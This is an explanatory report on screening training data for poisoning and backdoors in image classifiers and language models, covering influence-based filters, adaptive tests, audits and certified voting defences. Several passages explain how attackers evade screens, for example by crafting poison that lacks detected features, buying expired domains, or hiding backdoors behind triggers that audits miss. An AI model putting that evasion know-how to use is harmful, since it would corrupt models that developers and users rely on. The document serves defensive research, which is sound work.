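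GradSentry may have achieved perfect recall partly by separating long answers from short ones. Each token in an answer adds one direction to the output layer's gradient, so the gradient for a two-token answer has at most two non-zero singular values, and its entropy cannot exceed log 2 / log 16, or 0.25. The entropy can exceed 0.7 only if the answer has at least seven tokens. Clean answers to such questions are often a name or a date, while the attackers in these tests appended the same phrase, with a link, to every poisoned answer. Researchers could check this explanation by testing GradSentry on poisoned answers that are as long as the clean ones.

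All four attacks in these tests also used a trigger and a fixed response. Gradient-guided text may have neither, so the tests do not show whether GradSentry would find it.

### Tracing a failure back to the training data

A developer who has seen the model fail can use that failure to screen the training set. For example, if a trained classifier labels an otter as a dog, the developer could calculate each training image's influence on this prediction and remove the images with the highest scores.

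Li, Li and colleagues found EK-FAC and TRAK scores unreliable for finding poison in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared both with their own method, *Delta-Influence*. Each table cell gives recall, then precision, averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | Gradient matching, CIFAR-100 | Fixed patch, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 17%, 0.8% | 47%, 0.4% | 67%, 2.8% |
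| TRAK | 50%, 1.0% | 48%, 0.2% | 94%, 1.9% |
| Delta-Influence | 19%, 3.3% | 62%, 2.1% | 99%, 17.6% |

Gradient matching poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, so flagging images at random would give a precision of 1%. TRAK did no better than that, and EK-FAC did slightly worse.

Clean examples can also have high influence scores. A clean picture of a dog can make the model more likely to call an otter a dog, especially if the two animals look alike, so a simple threshold on the score cannot separate poison from useful data. The scores are also inaccurate for deep networks, as earlier tests with retrained models showed.

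Delta-Influence therefore measures how the scores change when the developer alters the misclassified photograph. The developer gives it a random label, blurs or rotates it, or changes its colours, and calculates each training image's influence again:

change in influence = influence on the altered photograph − influence on the original

Poisoned images support one wrong answer for one photograph, so their influence should drop when an alteration breaks the link between that photograph and that answer. The influence of clean images should change less, or in no consistent direction. Delta-Influence repeats the calculation with several alterations and flags any training image whose influence drops sharply in nearly all of them.

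Changing the label exposed most of the poison, while altering the picture mainly reduced false alarms. For the fixed patch on CIFAR-10, changing only the label gave 98% recall and 4% precision. Altering the picture as well raised precision to almost 18%.

Against gradient matching, Delta-Influence found only 19% of the CIFAR-10 poison, but removing the flagged images and retraining reduced the attack success rate to zero. When Li, Li and colleagues put those images back and removed the other 81% of the poison instead, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that a few poisoned images cause nearly all of the attack's effect, which would also help explain why Deep k-NN stopped most attacks after finding so few. The comparison is flawed, though, because the flagged images included about 2,800 clean ones, some of which may also have supported the wrong prediction, while the other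 set contained none. A cleaner test would remove only the 97 flagged poisons.

Removing the images flagged by Delta-Influence and retraining brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets. The best alternatives did so in three of the six. However, the researchers tuned the thresholds of all the methods on a validation set to balance detection against false alarms. A developer without labelled examples of the same poison could not tune them this way.

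Delta-Influence also requires a model trained on the poisoned data and at least one input that triggers the failure. In targeted poisoning, that input may be a single photograph known only to the attacker. A known poisoned training image is an unreliable substitute. When Li, Li and colleagues started from one, the method stopped the attack on CIFAR-100 but left it fully effective on CIFAR-10. These requirements make Delta-Influence more useful for investigating an incident than for screening data nobody has trained on.

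### Influence screens for language models

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) combined influence scores with content checks for models that summarise documents. Their poison was explicit and had no trigger. They altered the reference summaries in the training data, for example by reversing a summary's sentiment, adding abuse, changing a fact or introducing a demographic stereotype.

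One screening method first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data. It then estimates each example's influence on the model's loss over 1,000 clean documents and selects the 20% of examples with the largest positive or negative scores. Separate tools check these examples for mismatched sentiment, unsafe language, factual errors or biased descriptions. Calculating the influence scores took about 14 minutes for the smaller models and three hours for the larger ones.

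When 10% of the data was poisoned, the 20% of examples with the highest influence contained 71% to 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack's aim. Explicit poison thus had unusually high influence, unlike the gradient-matching poison in the image tests. Thota and Nilizadeh report precision of 86% to 96% and recall of 84% to 94% after the content checks.

The recall figures may give the share of poison found among the candidates that passed the first step. They cannot refer to all the poison, because one model's results show recall rising from 86% after the first step to 93% after a later check, and later checks cannot recover poison that the first step missed. If recall covers only those candidates, the complete screen found about 60% to 80% of the poison. Spreading the poison across low, medium and high influence scores reduced the reported recall from 90% to 74%.

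The content checks also depend on knowing what kind of change to expect. A developer who checks for sentiment and abuse might miss summaries that favour one supplier. Running the checks on the entire dataset would show how much the influence step adds.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleLoRIF, a method that makes this kind of comparison fast enough for a large fine-tuning set. SimpleLoRIF compares the gradient of each training example with the gradients of unsafe responses. It omits the inverse Hessian because it only needs to rank the examples. It calculates gradients for only the last four blocks of the transformer and compresses them into short lists of numbers. Processing 939,343 examples with a model of 600 million parameters took about an hour on eight graphics processors.

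The method needs a set of responses that show the unwanted behaviour. Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe responses from a public dataset and removed the 20% of training examples whose gradients best matched those of the unsafe responses. They then fine-tuned three other small models on the rest and attacked the models with text designed to make them comply with harmful requests.

| Model | Attack success rate, all data | After filtering by a language model | After filtering by gradients |
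|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Filtering by gradients lowered the attacks' success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points. Filtering by a language model that rated the safety of each text removed the same amount of data but made almost no difference. The models kept most of their performance on other tasks. However, the developer loses about 188,000 examples, and the attacks still succeed 30% to 41% of the time.

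Nobody had poisoned the training set in this experiment, so it concerns unintended damage from ordinary data. A second experiment is somewhat closer to a poisoning attack. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Reddy and colleagues took two such models and compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the models' own harmful answers. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 60% of the time for one model and 87% of the time for the other, compared with 50% by chance. The models had already learned the bad behaviour, so these figures describe an investigation after training. The 60% result would also be a weak basis for deleting data.

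### What a developer needs before screening

The screens that best separate poisoned examples from clean ones tend to require information that a developer may not have. Deep k-NN, spectral signatures and activation clustering need features from a trained network but no example of an attack. SAGE and Delta-Influence need evidence that an attack has taken place, and SimpleLoRIF needs examples of the behaviour the developer wants to prevent.

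| Screen | Model required | Known examples required | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, quality selection | A ready-made classifier | None | Text: overtly harmful and benign-looking examples |
| Deep k-NN | One that supplies image features | None | Images: gradient matching, feature-based attacks |
| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | One trained on the suspect data | None | Images: gradient matching, triggers |
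| SAGE | One trained on other images | 2 poisons and 20 clean images | Images: gradient matching, feature-based attacks, triggers |
| EPIC | The one in training | None | Images: gradient matching, feature-based attacks |
| GradSentry | The one the developer will fine-tune | None | Text: triggers with a fixed response |
| Delta-Influence | One trained on the suspect data | 1 input that shows the failure | Images: gradient matching, triggers |
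| Thota and Nilizadeh | One trained on the suspect data | Clean documents, plus checks for expected aims | Text: explicit poison without triggers |
| SimpleLoRIF | A small language model | A set of unwanted responses | Text: ordinary data that weakens safety |

None of these studies tests a screen based on neighbours, gradients or influence against text that an attacker edited using gradients. Reddy and colleagues note that the older image screens assume poisoned examples share a label and form a separate group, while GraCeFul and GradSentry assume a trigger and a fixed response. Text edited as in *Infusion* need not meet either assumption. A developer could run several of these screens on such data, but could not use their published recall figures to estimate how much poison they missed.

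## Testing a screen and deciding what else to require

Developers have to test a screen on their own data to know how well it would protect that data. They add known poison to a copy of the training set, run the screen, train a model on what remains and check whether the attack still works.

### Running the test

The developer first decides which behaviour to protect and how to measure it. The criterion should be specific enough to test, such as "the model refuses at least 95% of these 500 harmful requests". The developer should also set the screen's threshold at this point, because tuning it after seeing which examples are poisoned would make the screen look more accurate than it is.

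Next, the developer sets aside clean data to measure how many good examples the screen discards and how well the trained model performs its normal task. Some screens also compare suspect examples with a clean reference set, and even slight contamination can ruin that comparison. Han and colleagues cite a study in which five such screens performed far worse once a little under 1% of the reference set was poisoned. One did worse than guessing when just one of its 100 reference images was poisoned. If 1% of a training set is poisoned, 100 examples drawn from it at random have a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned example (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Clean data should therefore come from a source the attacker could not have reached.

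The developer then poisons several copies of the training set. Some copies contain explicit poison, some contain random edits, and some contain the same number of edits guided by gradients from a surrogate model. Comparing the random and guided edits shows whether gradient guidance strengthens the attack or makes the poison harder to find. The developer needs several poison sets of each kind, because the choice of examples alone can determine whether a backdoor works.

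After screening, the developer trains a model on each of the following:

| Training set | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Clean, unscreened | Normal performance, and how often the behaviour appears without poison |
| Clean, screened | What the screen costs when there is no attack |
| Poisoned, unscreened | Whether the attack works at all |
| Poisoned, with as many examples removed at random | The effect of having less data |
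| Poisoned, screened | The attack success that remains |

These runs should use the developer's normal batch size and training length, and each should be repeated with several seeds. The third run is easy to skip, but it is needed to check whether the attack would have failed even without the screen.

The test report should give the average and worst-case attack success rates that remain after screening, the amount of clean data discarded, and any loss of ordinary performance. Fendley and colleagues use a separate measure, persistence, for how well an attack survives later clean training and other changes. A developer who tests a pretraining corpus should therefore measure attack success again after fine-tuning.

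### Why the detection rate misleads

A screen with a high detection rate, or recall, can still leave enough poison for the attack to work. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter that removed 99% of the poison from a set of voice commands but left 54 poisoned examples. In the same experiments, a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to raise the attack success rate sharply, while accuracy on ordinary commands stayed at about 95%.

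Low recall can be misleading too, since some image screens missed most of the gradient-matching poison but stopped most of the attacks. A screen can also stop an attack by discarding far too much data. In Han and colleagues' tests on newer backdoors, only one rival screen reduced attack success well below what their own screen achieved, and the model trained on the data it kept was less than 50% accurate.

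A screen's usefulness also depends on how rare the poison is. The illustrative figures below assume a screen that detects 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

| | Web-scale corpus | Fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| Total examples | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Poison count | 250 | 50 |
| Poisoned examples flagged | 225 | 45 |
| Clean examples flagged | about 1 million | about 100 |
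| Share of flagged examples that are poisoned | 0.02% | 31% |
| Poisoned examples left | 25 | 5 |

The screen flags about 145 examples in the fine-tuning set, which one person can check in two and a half hours at a minute each. At that pace, checking the million flagged documents in the larger corpus would take one person about eight years.

The developer could delete all of those documents unread and lose 1% of the corpus. That would leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments, where 250 succeeded. But an attacker who expected this screen could plant 2,500 documents so that about 250 remained. The screen therefore makes the attacker supply ten times as many documents, which would stop some attackers but make little difference to others.

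The screen could wrongly flag only about two in every million clean documents for half of its flags in the larger corpus to be correct. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing the screen on about 1.3 million clean documents without a false alarm, and few developers have that much text they can be sure is clean.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the screen

The arithmetic above assumes that the screen catches 90% of whatever the attacker plants, but an attacker who knows how the screen works can look for poison that it misses. An adaptive test measures how much the screen catches when the person making the poison has full knowledge of the defence.

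In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied five screens that discarded unusual examples, such as those far from their nearest neighbours or from the average of their class. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these screens, so someone running a conventional test would have concluded that the screens worked.

They then designed three attacks to evade the screens, one of which used influence functions. Even with the screens in place, adding 3% poison raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Screens that looked for isolated examples failed because the poisoned examples lay close to one another. To get past the other screens, the researchers searched only among examples that those screens would accept.

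These were linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about deep networks or attackers with less information. But the screens failed for a reason that also applies beyond linear models. Once a screen treats some feature as evidence of poison, an attacker can search for poison that lacks this feature and still has the intended effect. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes this as the central difficulty in detecting poison.

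Draganov and colleagues gave the extra knowledge to the defender instead. Their poison, which was not gradient-guided, made models favour a chosen person, country or religion. In the strongest tests, the defender knew both the method and the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after each defence, averaged over four targets, with the lowest and highest results. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

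| Defence | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% of examples at random (control) | 60% | 36–78% |
| Word frequency, attack unknown | 63% | 36–84% |
| Word frequency, compared with a clean version of the data | 61% | 34–84% |
| Language model as judge, attack unknown | 54% | 34–74% |
| Language model as judge, attack fully described | 50% | 32–68% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 33% | 22–52% |
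| Activation clustering | 50% | 30–64% |
| Spectral signatures | 63% | 36–78% |
| SPECTRE, a statistical outlier filter | 58% | 36–82% |
| Isolation forest, another outlier filter | 57% | 32–76% |
| Classifier trained on this poison | 32% | 0–56% |

The four word-frequency and judge filters flagged at most 6% of the poison. The two versions given no information about the attack flagged 4% and 8% of clean data, so they flagged poison no more often than clean data. Both caught every example of an older backdoor with a visible trigger, so a developer who had tested them only on that backdoor would have trusted them too much.

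Of the 11 defences the poison is claimed to have survived, one was the random control and two others helped considerably. Paraphrasing cut the average from 60% to 33%, and the trained classifier stopped one of the four attacks completely. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing marginal, which understates them. Still, paraphrasing every answer did not make the data safe, and no real defender would have samples of the exact poison to train a classifier on.

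The datasets in these tests also consisted entirely of poison. A filter that removes 6% of such a dataset leaves only poison, and a clustering method has no clean examples to separate from the poisoned ones. The results would be more useful to most developers if the poison had been a small minority. In a version with a trigger, half of the data was clean, and the attack still survived the fully informed judge and paraphrasing.

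An adaptive test can show that a screen fails, but passing the test shows only that the screen withstood the attacks those testers tried. The developer should therefore report how many poison sets the testers made and how many trial runs they had.

### Records, source limits and audits

Since a skilled attacker may get past any screen, developers also need measures that don't depend on recognising poison. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from with checks of the whole dataset and audits of the trained model.

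Records are most useful when an attacker changes data after someone else has approved it. Han and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million web images it lists, by buying expired domains. If the list stored a digital fingerprint of each original file, a developer could reject any file that had since changed, though this would also reject harmlessly resized copies. Fingerprints don't help if the content was poisoned from the start, but a record of where it came from at least lets the developer find and remove everything else from the same source.

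A limit on how much any one source can contribute works even when nobody suspects that source. If a developer accepts at most 20 examples from each contractor, an attacker who needs 50 has to control three contractors. This is a serious obstacle if the developer checks identities and pays people under contract. But on the open web, an attacker can register three domains in a few minutes, or post comments on hundreds of other people's sites. The developer should apply the limit within each subject or class as well as to the whole dataset.

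Audits after training look for the behaviour itself, so their success depends on whether the auditor tests the right kind of task. Sun and colleagues found the attacker's chosen content in 39% of poems, on average, but in fewer than 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks. At those rates, about eight of 20 poems would contain it, but probably none of 20 answers to unrelated tasks. If the auditor doesn't know what to look for, it helps to give the same prompts to the original model and compare the answers.

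Draganov and colleagues also tried several audits. When they asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, a judge model found something wrong in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another at length, barely distinguished poisoned models from the unpoisoned one. Direct questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. An auditor would not normally know the trigger, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

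### Training on separate parts and voting

Voting is the only measure discussed here with a mathematical guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into separate parts, trained one model on each and took the answer with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on the example's content, so adding an example doesn't move any others. An inserted example can therefore influence only one model, whatever the example contains.

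Suppose 55 models vote on a photograph, with 35 for "otter" and 20 for "dog". At worst, each inserted example changes one vote from "otter" to "dog", which reduces the lead by two:

after 7 inserted examples: 28 for otter, 27 for dog

after 8 inserted examples: 27 for otter, 28 for dog

The answer is certain to withstand seven inserted examples. In general,

insertions withstood = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded down

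The lead counts as one vote smaller if the runner-up would win a tie, but for this vote the answer is seven either way.

Editing an example counts as deleting the old version and inserting the new one. The two versions may belong to different parts, so a single edit can change two votes, and the guarantee for the same 35 to 20 vote covers only three edits. This matters because most gradient-guided attacks on images edit existing examples.

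Getting this guarantee lowers accuracy, because each model learns from much less data. In Levine and Feizi's results below, the last column gives the number of insertions or deletions under which at least half of the test images were still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy | Total training time on one graphics processor | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
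| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 96% | 6.6 hours | 448 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89% | 2.2 hours | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70% | 1.2 hours | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 56% | 2.4 hours | 5 |

Ordinary models classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Splitting the dataset into 250 parts instead of 50 reduced accuracy and weakened the guarantee, because models trained on only 200 images each were too weak to predict the same labels consistently. Even with 50 parts, the guarantee covers only nine insertions or four edits, while the gradient-matching tests on this dataset used 500 edited images.

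Levine and Feizi also have a version that kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at about 90%, but its guarantee covers only changed labels. It assumes the images are trustworthy, so it offers no guarantee against clean-label poison.

The loss of accuracy is worse on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used a small-image version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. A single model classified 52.5% of images correctly, three models voting together 35.9%, and sixteen 18.3%. With sixteen parts, total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9 hours because the networks trained on the separate parts were narrower, but classifying 50,000 images took about two minutes instead of 15 seconds.

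Voting can help against far more poisoned examples than the guarantee covers, because one poisoned example rarely changes a model's answer. Sixteen models can guarantee resistance to at most eight insertions. But when Wang and Feizi poisoned 32 images with a large visible patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded 23% of the time against sixteen models and 70% of the time against one. With 384 poisoned images, it succeeded at least 97% of the time against both. Wang and Feizi explain the protection by showing that an attack tends to weaken when the dataset shrinks, even if the poisoned fraction stays the same.

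In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended voting to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to insert or delete at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool. By their definition, an edit again counts as two changes.

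The 500 models together chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The main results don't compare them with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, which would show how much splitting the examples reduced accuracy. Running the models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. More processors would shorten the response time but not reduce the total computation.

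Free text is harder to protect than a choice of tool. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on separate parts of a dataset that teaches a model which answers people prefer. If an attacker inserted nine examples, basic voting could guarantee the first token of the answer for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Voting did much better than these guarantees suggest against an actual attack that altered 10% of the data, reducing the highest attack success rate from 49% to under 6%.

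### Choosing measures for a small fine-tuning set

With a dataset of 10,000 examples, a developer can run the full test procedure with several poison sets and seeds. People can also read every flagged example, although reading won't expose every kind of poison. Contributors are usually few enough to identify, so the developer can limit how many examples each one supplies. That limit should be below the smallest number of poisoned examples that worked in the developer's own tests.

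Sun and colleagues found another measure that takes few extra resources. Fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict only the answers, but training it to predict the prompts as well substantially reduced the attack's success. Developers should include this measure in an adaptive test before relying on it.

Voting suits tasks with short, definite answers, such as choosing a tool or a category. With 100 examples per part, as in Ghitu and Wicker's experiment, 10,000 examples make 100 parts, and a unanimous vote could withstand up to 50 insertions. A set of 1,000 examples makes ten parts and can withstand at most five insertions. Sun and colleagues added ten poisoned examples to a set of that size.

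### Choosing measures for a web-scale corpus

Nobody can read a meaningful share of 100 million documents or pretrain a large model again for each test. A developer can test explicit backdoors on a small model instead, since model size barely affected the number of poisoned documents needed. There is no comparable evidence for gradient-guided edits, so a small model's resistance to them is weak evidence that a large one would resist them too.

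Automatic deletion is practical at this scale if the screen discards only about 1% of the clean text. Fingerprints and source records also take relatively little effort if the developer collects them along with the data, but reconstructing them later may be impossible. Limits on how much text comes from each domain stop the simplest attacks but miss comments posted across many sites.

Guaranteeing protection by having separately pretrained models vote is not feasible. Withstanding 250 inserted documents would require a lead of about 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models, each trained on 0.2% of the corpus. All of them would have to run to produce each answer.

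Some poison may therefore remain in the corpus, and a developer has to rely partly on later clean training to weaken it, which does not always work. A developer with a limited budget does better to apply the strictest controls to the fine-tuning set, because it is small enough to check properly.
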